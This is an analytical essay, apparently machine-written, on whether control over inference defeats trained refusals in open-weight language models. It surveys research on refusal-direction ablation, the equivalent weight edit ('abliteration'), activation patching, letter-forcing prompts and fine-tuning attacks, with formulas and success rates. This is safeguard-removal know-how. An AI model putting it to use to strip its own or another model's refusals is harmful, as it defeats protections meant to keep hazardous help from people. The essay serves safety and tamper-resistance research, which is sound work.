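# Whether control over inference defeats every trained refusal in released AI models

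## Released weights, refusal training and control over inference

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before release, developers usually train such a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. People in AI safety disagree about whether that training can restrain someone who has the parameters. One argument is that it cannot, even in principle, because whoever runs the model can read and change every number it computes. On this view, some change exists that turns the refusal into an answer, so a capability is safe only if the model never had it.

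The dispute matters because developers cannot take back a model's weights once they have released them. When outside evaluators found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose downloaded copies nobody can recall. That model had over three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when the paper was written.

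### From prompt to text

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. A released model is essentially a file of these weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights for each input. They exist only while the model runs, unless someone stores them.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they produce text. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. It looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and a stack of layers refines these vectors in sequence. In each layer, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector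 separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs.

The layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule for one layer as

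vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

and, when they follow it back to the start, the vector at any depth turns out to be the initial token vector plus everything that attention and MLP parts have added since. This running sum, one per token, is the residual stream. In the field's vocabulary components "read from" the stream and "write to" it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues treat, for a fixed input, as little more than a change of scale.)

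*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that in standard transformers the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. What layer 5 computes, for example, can affect layer 20 only through the sum that the stream carries. A person who can edit everything that goes into that sum therefore controls all the input to the later layers.

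### What refusal training does, and what a filter does

Refusal training rewards the model for declining certain requests. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) use both on a small scale in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example replies, some of them refusals, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make such replies more probable. Only about one in a thousand of the examples that Glass and colleagues used were refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies and a second model, the reward model, scores them. Harmful replies score low, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make them less probable. Glass and colleagues call this a much sparser signal than a written-out refusal.

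Refusal training changes a model's weights somewhat. No separate part of the file holds the refusals for a user to delete, so refusal training looks sturdier than the other common safeguard, a filter. A filter is a second program that inspects prompts or replies and blocks the bad ones. Users can't avoid it on a company's own servers, because the company runs both programs and users see only the final output. Someone who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter. Casper and colleagues think such filters are worth releasing alongside open weights, but call them trivial for anyone with access to the model to disable. Usage monitoring and identity checks fail for the same reason, since they too depend on a company controlling access to the model.

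Every copy of a model includes its trained refusals. The host cannot leave them out when installing the model, but it can interfere while the model runs.

### Inference control

Inference control is the ability to read and set any value a model computes while it runs. Anyone who hosts a model has this control, because the model is then ordinary software on their own machine, but customers of a chat service do not. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, use it routinely, and three of their operations are enough to define it.

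The simplest intervention is to overwrite a value. The host pauses the run at some layer, replaces the computed value with another, and lets the run continue. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zero, an average over other inputs and a random draw among the usual substitutes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that the target may be a whole layer, a single attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention block) or a single neuron.

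A host can also skip a component by leaving its term out of the sum. Models often tolerate this well. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. But the effect depends heavily on which layer is removed. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that in GPT-2-Medium, a small and old model, removing layer 5 reduced mean accuracy over a set of tasks by 1.6 per cent, while removing layer 0 reduced it by 18.0 per cent. Without layer 0, the model scored zero on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A host can therefore skip any component, but many of the possible skips leave the model useless.

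The third operation overwrites activations with stored ones from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In a harmless example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They then run the model on a parallel sentence about the Eiffel Tower and store the activations. When they rerun the same Colosseum sentence with the activation at one position in layer 20 taken from the Eiffel Tower run, the model answers "Paris". In their browser tool, users do this by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. Of the 32 people without machine-learning training who used it, 21 went on to try their own prompts, so the operation evidently takes little skill once someone has built the tool. Knowing which cell to drag to undo a refusal is harder, and the Colosseum example doesn't show how to do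 that.

Prompting differs from all this because a prompt sets only the input, and the input and weights then determine every activation. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) consider steering, in which the host adds a fixed vector to the activations, and prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the resulting internal state. The possible prompts can be numbered one by one, while activation vectors fill a continuous space, so almost every point in that space corresponds to no prompt. The theorem concerns only exact equality of internal states, so it does not establish the paper's broader claim that no real prompt elicits the steered behaviour. A prompt may well lead to the same sentence through a different state. The theorem also covers adding a vector but not removing one. Even so, Mishra and colleagues seem right to warn that success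 with inference control does not show that users of a chat window could do the same. Similarly, a model that has resisted every clever prompt may still fail against a host who controls inference.

Fine-tuning falls outside control over inference. It continues training on new examples, which requires data and an optimiser, and it produces a changed weights file. Inference control itself requires neither data nor an optimiser, although finding a useful intervention might. The two methods are more alike than they look. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most steps inside a transformer have the form Wh + b, where h is the incoming vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed offset called a bias. Fine-tuning changes W, and sometimes b, while steering in effect changes only b. Either way, the next step receives a different vector, and nothing in that vector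 shows which method changed it.

### Removing a direction

Directional ablation is the intervention that matters most for the dispute. A residual-stream vector in a modern model has thousands of entries, and researchers often find that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in that space, which they describe by a vector r of length 1. A refusal direction is one along which requests the model refuses differ from requests it answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified one in each of 13 chat models. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that can switch refusal on and off may not be all of how a model represents refusal.

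Ablation takes a vector h and removes whatever part of it lies along r:

h' = h − r(r·h)

Here r·h is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. It measures how far h extends in the direction r. Take a space of only two dimensions, with r = (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and h = (5, 10). Then

r·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11

h' = (5, 10) − 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

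The new vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. The operation leaves the part of h perpendicular to r unchanged, at 2 units along (−0.8, 0.6). It removes one of two dimensions in this example but only one of thousands in a real model, which gives some reason to expect that the model will keep its other abilities, though only measurement can settle that.

Steering with a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the property was already present. Ablation removes exactly the amount present, so applying it a second time changes nothing.

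### The same operation as a change to the weights

Arditi and colleagues apply the formula at every token, after each attention block and each MLP. They also prove that a host can get the identical result by editing the weights once in advance instead of changing activations.

The proof is short. Suppose the stream at some point holds the vector x, and a component is about to add its output. That output has the form Wt, where t is what the component has computed so far and W is its last matrix. Ablating the sum gives

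(x + Wt) − r(r·(x + Wt)) = [x − r(r·x)] + [Wt − r(r·Wt)]

because ablation is linear: to ablate a sum is to ablate each term and then add. If the host has ablated everything written earlier, x has nothing along r and the first bracket is just x. Only the second bracket is left, and it depends on W and r alone, apart from t. The host can therefore compute a new matrix, W' = W − rrᵀW, which is the old one with the r-component removed from each of its columns. A component's output is always a weighted sum of the columns of its matrix. If no column points along r, no output can either.

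The earlier numbers show the same thing. Suppose the initial token vector is (5, 0) and one layer adds (0, 10), so the stream holds (5, 10) as before. Ablating the two vectors separately gives (3.2, −2.4) and (−4.8, 3.6), which sum to (−1.6, 1.2), the same result as ablating the total.

The argument starts at the initial token vectors and proceeds component by component, so the edit must reach every matrix and bias that writes to the stream. If the host misses one, the direction can return at that point. Layer normalisation does not break the argument when it acts on what a component reads, since that only affects t. If a design rescales a component's output before adding it to the stream, the edit would need to come after the rescaling.

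Only some interventions convert into an edit in this way. Ablation does because it applies the same linear operation to every input. *WAQS* (2026) extends the conversion to affine operations in general, meaning a linear operation plus a constant offset. Glass and colleagues say that the offset cannot be absorbed into the weights, whereas Xu and colleagues treat it as a change of bias. Both are right, since the offset does not fit into a weight matrix but does fit into a bias, if the model has one in the right place. An intervention generally has no equivalent edit of this simple kind if the host applies it to only some prompts or if it uses an activation from a separate run.

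Someone who can set every activation, however, can reproduce the effect of any weight edit, if necessary by running the edited model alongside the original and copying its activations across. Experiments with edited weights are therefore evidence about control over inference. If an edit removes a refusal, an intervention during inference can remove it too, but a failed edit doesn't show that every intervention would fail.

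The edit stays in the model file and adds no computation at run time, but later training can partly reverse its effect on behaviour. Glass and colleagues edited refusal out of five models, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90 per cent to 6 per cent. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data in which one example in a thousand was a refusal. The rate rose to 61 per cent, although the fine-tuning had reversed less than 1 per cent of the edit. The recovery therefore did not depend on restoring the old weights, which suggests that a model can produce refusals in more than one way. It offers little protection against a host who wants the refusals gone, because that host has no reason to run the further training.

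## The argument stated premise by premise

The argument against relying on trained refusals in released models has five steps:

1. Whoever runs the weights can set any value the model computes.
2. Refusal training leaves the withheld capability in the weights.
3. So some intervention makes the model give the withheld answer.
4. An attacker can find such an intervention at an acceptable cost.
5. So no trained refusal survives, and only the absence of the capability does.

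In this argument, a capability is the ability to produce a correct and usable answer, whether or not the model refuses to give it. Interventions include equivalent edits to the weights. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises. Step 3 is inferred from steps 1 and 2, and step 5 from all the others.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Researchers have stated most of its parts, often in passing while introducing an attack or a defence, but no single paper or forum post appears to set out all of it.

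### Who states which part

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) assumed that an attacker with an open model has complete access to its weights and activations. Later papers include the same assumption in their threat models, which list what an attacker can do. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes the attacker can inspect the weights, run any inference code, record and change activations, and edit the weights. Step 1 would be false of a model that people can run on their own machines but cannot practically fine-tune or edit. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility of distributing such a model instead of open weights, but its users would lose much of what makes open weights useful to them.

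*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. Kuo, Smith and Yadav observe that pretrained models already contain much harmful knowledge, so attackers who fine-tune a model are often removing a refusal rather than teaching it anything new. After testing two simple attacks on defended models, they conclude that safeguards remain vulnerable if they suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge in place. That amounts to steps 2 to 4 for the defences they tested. They do not claim step 5. They also propose a training method that makes refusals harder to ablate, which would make little sense if they thought every trained refusal was worthless.

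In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) also starts from steps 1 and 2, that whoever receives the weights controls the model's behaviour and that removing refusal leaves much of the underlying capability accessible. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who host a model may not need to change the weights, because they can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

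Casper and colleagues make the broader claim that an attacker can undo the safeguards on any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. They conclude that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. "Any model" presumably includes one whose developer kept hazardous material out of the training data. If so, their claim supports the first half of step 5 and counts against the second half.

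*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) gives an earlier, shorter version called the "Vulnerability Argument". Its claim is that a model is fundamentally unsafe if someone can easily remove its safety guards, however safe it is at inference time. The word "easily" stands in for most of step 4.

### A toy network with a gate

A network small enough to work by hand shows why step 3 can look obvious. Its requests are whole numbers, and the answer to a request x is its square, c(x) = x². Numbers above 10 count as harmful. A gate g(x) equals 1 for harmful requests and 0 for all others. The network refuses by returning −1, so its output is −1 if g(x) = 1 and c(x) otherwise. As a single sum:

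output = c(x) + g(x) × (−1 − c(x))

For x = 3 this gives 9 + 0 = 9. For x = 12 it gives 144 + (−1 − 144) = −1, a refusal.

The host can get 144 without knowing in advance that 12² is 144, by overwriting, skipping or replacing the second term. To overwrite it, the host lets the network compute g(12) = 1, changes the 1 to 0 and lets the sum finish as 144 + 0. To skip it, the host leaves the term out of the sum, just as one can leave a component's contribution out of the residual stream. To replace it, the host runs the network on 3, stores g(3) = 0, and uses that value in place of g(12) in a run on 12.

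Being able to change any value doesn't tell the host which one to change. A host who copies everything from the run on 3 into the run on 12 gets 9, a correct answer to the wrong request. The developer might also have built the gate the other way round, with a value p(x) that is 1 for permitted requests and 0 for harmful ones:

output = −1 + p(x) × (c(x) + 1)

Skipping the second term now makes the network refuse everything, including 3. The host has to set p to 1 instead.

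### Answers the model hides and answers it never computes

The network with gate g computes 144 in full and then cancels it. Call it a suppressing network. A branching network blocks the request before the calculation starts:

output = c((1 − g(x)) × x) − g(x)

For x = 12 the gate multiplies the input by 0, so the network squares 0, subtracts 1 and returns −1. For x = 3 it returns 9. A user who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell the suppressing network from the branching one, but a host can:

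| What the host does on request 12 | Suppressing network | Branching network |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network unchanged | −1 | −1 |
| Reads the value of c, changes nothing | 144 | 0 |
| Sets g to 0 from the start | 144 | 144 |
| Sets g to 0 only in the last step | 144 | 0 |

Step 3 holds for both networks. With the suppressing network, the host only has to read a value, while with the branching network, the host must step in before the calculation. The 0 in the bottom row is neither a refusal nor a correct answer, but a judge who only looked for refusals would count it as a successful attack. This affects how to read experiments, because researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a judge marks as complied with.

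If a language model apologizes and stops, it never does the computation that would have worked out the later parts of the answer. In that respect a real model resembles the branching network, even if its layers have already recalled some relevant facts. Finding no trace of the full answer during a refusal therefore does not show that the model lacks the capability.

Real models seem to contain something like a gate, though a less tidy one. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied refusal and political censorship in three small models. He describes an attention head in a middle layer that helps start a refusal, and later "amplifier" heads that strengthen it. When he ablated the gate head in Qwen3-8B, the contributions of five of the six later heads he tested fell. But swapping in that head's activation from a matched harmless prompt closed only about 1.1 per cent of the measured gap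 between the two prompts. Phi-4-mini still refused 30 times out of 30 after he ablated its gate head, and 18 times out of 30 after he intervened on 26 heads across several layers. So these refusals don't depend on a single g that a host can flip. The toy network shows what an intervention can do in principle, but not how many values a host must change in a real model.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also describes refusal as a gate that later training installs. In the open model OLMo-3, the refusal direction barely resembles the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests before that training. The cosine between them is 0.155, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. That fits the view that refusal is added to a model that could already answer. It doesn't establish step 2, because the training that adds refusal may also damage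 the model's ability to answer.

### The existence claim

Steps 1 to 3 make up the existence claim, which is that some intervention makes the model give the withheld answer. Taken literally, this claim is too easy to satisfy, because a host who can set every value can set the last layer's activations so that the model prints any text, including a page copied from a book. The host can likewise make a network that never learned to square numbers return 144 by writing 144 into its output.

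If supplying the answer counted as an intervention, the existence claim would be true even of models that never had the capability, and a missing capability would fail the same test as a trained refusal. So the claim must exclude such interventions. A reasonable test is to fix the intervention before choosing the request. Setting g to 0 passes because the same change gives 144 for 12, 225 for 15 and 1,600 for 40, whereas writing 144 into the output works only for 12. Directional ablation also does well on this test, because a host can choose one direction in advance and use it on requests that played no part in the choice.

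With the restriction in place, step 3 needs step 2. To support step 3, "in the weights" in step 2 has to mean that the trained weights still compute the right answer once the refusal is disabled. It isn't enough that the model gave the answer before refusal training, because that training could also have damaged the squaring, so that c(12) came out as 139. Opening the gate would then produce 139. A host who still had the old weights could run the old network alongside and copy its activations into the trained one, but then the old network would be supplying the answer.

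That is nearly the same claim as step 3. The logic from step 1 to step 3 is sound, but most of the possible doubt about the existence claim is doubt about step 2, which only experiments on real models can settle.

### The search claim

Step 4 is the search claim, which does not follow from the existence claim. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but a thief may have to try them all to find it.

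A change to the toy network shows the gap. Suppose it squares harmful numbers correctly only when 100 internal on-off values hold one particular pattern, which no ordinary request produces. An intervention exists, since a host could set the 100 values to that pattern. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a host who tried a billion a second would need about 20 trillion years on average to find the right one.

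The search is hard only if the calculation itself uses the pattern, as decryption uses a key. If the network merely compares the pattern with a stored copy and passes on a yes or a no, the host can change the no to a yes without finding the pattern. Ordinary refusal training rewards refusals but doesn't make the answer depend on such a secret, although some researchers deliberately train locks into models. The example shows that a pattern can exist without being practical to find, but it gives little reason to expect that an ordinary refusal will be hard to remove.

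*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* draws a closely related line for attackers who fine-tune. A model has strong resistance if its measured harmfulness never rises above a threshold φ, however long the attacker trains:

harmfulness after t training steps ≤ φ, for every t

A model has weak resistance if the attacker can get past φ but needs more training steps than the budget allows. Strong resistance would make the existence claim false for fine-tuning attacks, whereas weak resistance would defeat only the search claim.

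Much of the published disagreement is about that budget. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported that some people considered tamper resistance, the ability of a safeguard to withstand deliberate modification, to be intractable. They disagreed, but assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps and would not use a large fraction of the compute needed to pretrain the model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* also assumes an attacker with limited resources, whereas *INSEP* (2026), another proposed defence, assumes one with "effectively unbounded offline compute".

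With unlimited computing power, the search claim would almost follow from the existence claim, because the attacker could try every intervention in turn. It would not follow completely, because the attacker must also recognise success. A refusal is easy to spot, but someone who doesn't know what 12² is cannot tell from the output alone that 144 is right and 139 is wrong.

For some defences, a proof shows both that an attack exists and how the work needed to find it grows with model size. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, studied methods that rescale a model's weights to make fine-tuning extremely slow without changing the model's outputs. They built one that takes under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. They then proved that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training against a broad class of such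 methods, including their own, with work that grows linearly with model size. However, the theorem is about fine-tuning and doesn't establish how much work it takes to find a refusal mechanism among a model's activations.

Attackers also differ in which drawbacks they will accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. But the average user's skill may not matter much, because once one competent person has found an intervention that converts into a weight edit, that person can upload the edited file for everyone else to use. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly modified to have no safeguards.

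The search claim can also become true after release, as attacks get cheaper. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates this effect for fine-tuning. If better hardware and algorithms together make a given result 4.2 times cheaper each year, costs fall about 74-fold in three years. A safeguard that must still cost $10,000 to remove then has to cost roughly $700,000 to remove today. If only hardware improves, making the result 1.4 times cheaper each year, costs fall 2.7-fold and $27,000 would be enough. The post treats the faster rate as uncertain, and the two results differ too much to rely on either.

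### Whether only absence survives

If the search claim holds for every trained refusal, then no trained refusal protects a released model against a capable attacker, which is the first half of step 5. Published attacks don't prove this for all refusals, because they are evidence only about the refusals researchers tested. A defence that stops one attack doesn't refute it either. *INSEP* reports refusals that persist when the attacker estimates a refusal direction and removes it, even if the attacker uses prompts unrelated to the training data. But step 4 requires only that the attacker can find some intervention that works, and the attacker could look for a different one.

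The second half, that only absence survives, needs the further premise that nothing lies between a refusal and an absent capability. Steps 1 to 4 don't address this premise, and several defenses might lie between the two. In the toy network, a developer could arrange for a forced gate to release 154 instead of 144. The host would defeat the refusal but get a wrong number, with no sign that it was wrong. Russinovich trains language models to do something similar, so that an attacked model gives fluent answers with false critical details. A lock of the kind described above would also lie between refusal and absence, as would a "self-destructing" model, which Kuo and colleagues describe as losing its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it for harm. Each of these defenses may fail for its own reasons, but the failure of refusals doesn't show that they fail, and step 5 holds only if they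 all do.

The absence that step 5 recommends also has to be limited to one capability, in a model that keeps the rest. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless.

The case for leaving a capability out of a model is strong against inference control, since a host who opens every gate in the model still can't use a capability it lacks. The case is weaker against further training, because the attacker can use training to add the missing capability. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a mathematical example in which the released model contains no information, in the statistical sense, about the target task, yet a single training step recovers it.

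## Whether refusal training leaves the capability in place

Step 2 is the claim that refusal training leaves the capability in the weights. The obvious way to test it is to disable the refusal and grade the model's answers for correctness. Researchers have mostly counted how often the model complies once refusal is disabled, without grading its answers. Grading them would require realistic dangerous questions with expert solutions, and publishing such a set would itself be hazardous.

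### Turning refusal off and on

Arditi and colleagues ran the founding experiment on 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the refusal direction lowered refusal rates, and the models wrote replies that a separate classifier marked as unsafe. Arditi and colleagues describe the equivalent weight edit as nearly eliminating refusal.

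They also ran the test in reverse, adding the direction to the activations while giving the models 100 harmless instructions. The models refused instructions they would normally answer. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Because adding the direction can produce refusals of harmless requests, this test rules out the explanation that ablation merely breaks something refusals need.

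On a second test set, HarmBench, the attack success rate on 159 requests after the weight edit was between 78 and 84 per cent for three Qwen models. For three Llama-2 models it was 4 to 23 per cent with the developer's default system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) and 61 to 80 per cent without it. The host decides whether to include a system prompt, so the higher figures are the relevant ones. The lower figures suggest that some refusal survives the removal of one direction, and how many directions refusal occupies is a separate dispute.

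None of this involved checking whether the answers were correct. One request in the paper was for an article defaming a US president, which Llama-3 8B wrote after ablation. Almost any chat model can write such an article if it complies, but a model can comply with a request that takes specialist knowledge and still get the answer wrong.

### What ablation does to other abilities

Arditi and colleagues checked for damage by running standard benchmarks before and after the edit. In the largest model of each family, scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by between −0.7 and +1.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), a later study of cybersecurity refusals, also found MMLU scores preserved in every model and at every strength of ablation tested.

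The exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Those five models all lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), the loss was 7.1 points, although scores on MMLU and two other benchmarks changed by at most one point. Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, subjects on which models are often trained to be cautious. Removing that caution could lower a model's score without removing any knowledge. But the court study treats the drop as a real loss of truthfulness, and the drop would matter to someone relying on the model's answers under either interpretation.

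The court study also found that the unmodified model sometimes softened criminal material instead of refusing to handle it, which a count of refusals would miss. Reviewers flagged 12.3 per cent of its summaries as sanitised, compared with 3.7 per cent after ablation. Translation quality barely changed, falling by 0.01 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale. The model evidently could already produce the fuller summaries before ablation.

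### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

If refusal is a separate step added to a model that can already answer, it should be possible to change the refusal without changing other parts of the computation. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this for one such part, the model's assessment of whether a request is harmful, in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

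Chat software wraps each request in a template, so a few template tokens follow the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the end of the request with activations at the end of the template. Models usually refuse harmful requests, which makes the effects of harm and refusal hard to separate, so they looked at harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. Activations for the accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but resembled those for other accepted requests at the end of the template. The activations therefore sort mainly by harm at the earlier position and by refusal at the later one.

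Zhao and colleagues then added a question to the end of harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer is no. Adding the direction associated with harmfulness tended to change the model's answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. A host can therefore push a model towards refusing without changing its assessment of the request. They also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed the models' internal assessment of harm.

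This is consistent with refusal training blocking a capability without removing it, but it is indirect evidence for step 2. A model could recognise a request as dangerous without being able to fulfil it, just as most people can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous without knowing how to make a bomb.

### Right answers to refused questions

More direct evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, has 3,668 expert-written questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options. They test knowledge related to hazardous work but not itself hazardous to publish. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the options and put every question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times. Llama refused in about 10 per cent of the runs and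 Qwen in about 1 per cent.

Without changing the weights or activations, they also asked the same questions with the options restored and an instruction to reply with one letter. Refusals almost disappeared, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its ten open-ended runs. Both models answered the questions they tended to refuse about as accurately as those they never refused. If refusal training had erased the knowledge behind the refused questions, accuracy on them should have been lower.

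Epifantsev and colleagues traced how the model produces the letter before a refusal forms by estimating its most likely output token at each layer. When Llama was asked an open-ended question, the probability of a refusal's opening word rose gradually from about layer 11. With the letter instruction, the correct letter's probability jumped between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal never built up. For questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine between its activations and the refusal direction at layer 11 was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended form and under 0.04 in the multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

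One experiment tested whether choosing a letter suppresses the refusal by disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letter. The correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal's opening word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The effect was small and did not appear in Qwen3-8B, so the mechanism is less certain than the behaviour. Step 2 depends only on the behaviour.

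Multiple-choice answers are limited evidence of capability, though. A model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right, and Epifantsev and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Picking the right reagent from four is also much easier than planning and correcting a long procedure. The result is good evidence that refused facts remain in the weights, but weak evidence about longer tasks.

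### Dangerous capability and model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to put a number on what removing the refusals releases. For each model they multiplied two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters it rates most probable, so a tendency to refuse cannot hide it. Compliance is the share of open-ended dangerous requests that a judge marks as answered. The safety gap is the difference in accuracy times compliance between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

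They tested Llama-3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters (1B to 405B) and Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. These are their biology results, with the products worked out from their rounded figures:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
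| Llama 3B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Llama 405B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
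| Qwen 72B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

"After" means after ablation, except for the 405B model, which Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful examples because they could not ablate it. The smallest Qwen model (0.5B) is missing because ablation failed on it. It complied with 74 per cent of the biology requests as released.

Ablating refusals changed accuracy in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by no more than 0.02 in any model. Compliance rose to 98 per cent or more in every ablated model from 8B upwards. The gap between the released and ablated models also widens with size. Tested as released, the 72B Qwen model would rank as less dangerous than the 1.5B one because it refuses more, but ablation reverses the ranking.

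Some of the widening comes from differences in compliance, not knowledge. The product after ablation more than doubles between the 1B and 70B Llama models, and about half of that growth occurs because ablation left more refusals in the smallest model. The dip at 405B likewise reflects the different attack. Among Llama models fine-tuned on the harmful examples, the product rises at every step, from 0.33 at 1B to 0.68 at 405B.

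The product also depends on the assumption that a model that gets 82 per cent of benign questions right would be right in 82 per cent of its replies to dangerous requests, but nobody marked those replies. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overestimates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the benign stand-ins.

In their data, fine-tuning Llama 8B on harmful examples left its multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology questions at 0.73, but the rated quality of its written answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 0.93 to 0.70. Ablation hardly affected the same model's written answers, which scored 0.92. So an attacked model can keep its WMDP accuracy and still write worse answers, and how much worse depends on the method used to remove refusals.

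### Compliance without competence

Compliance figures don't show whether a model can do what it agrees to do. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Willing but Unable* by asking three sizes of a Qwen coding model to rewrite safe Python programs so that they contained a well-known security flaw. Such programs are useful for training flaw detectors. Three analysis tools checked the output, and two of the researchers reviewed everything that any tool flagged.

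The 14B model refused every request. The 7B model refused 73 per cent of the requests built on one collection of programs and 5 per cent of those built on another, and the 3B model hardly ever refused. Carleo and colleagues then removed refusal directions from the weights, an edit that they and many hobbyists call abliteration. Refusals fell to zero or nearly so at every size, but success did not become equal:

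| Model | Success after the edit |
|---|---|
| 3B | 25–48% |
| 7B | 89–90% |
| 14B | 88–97% |

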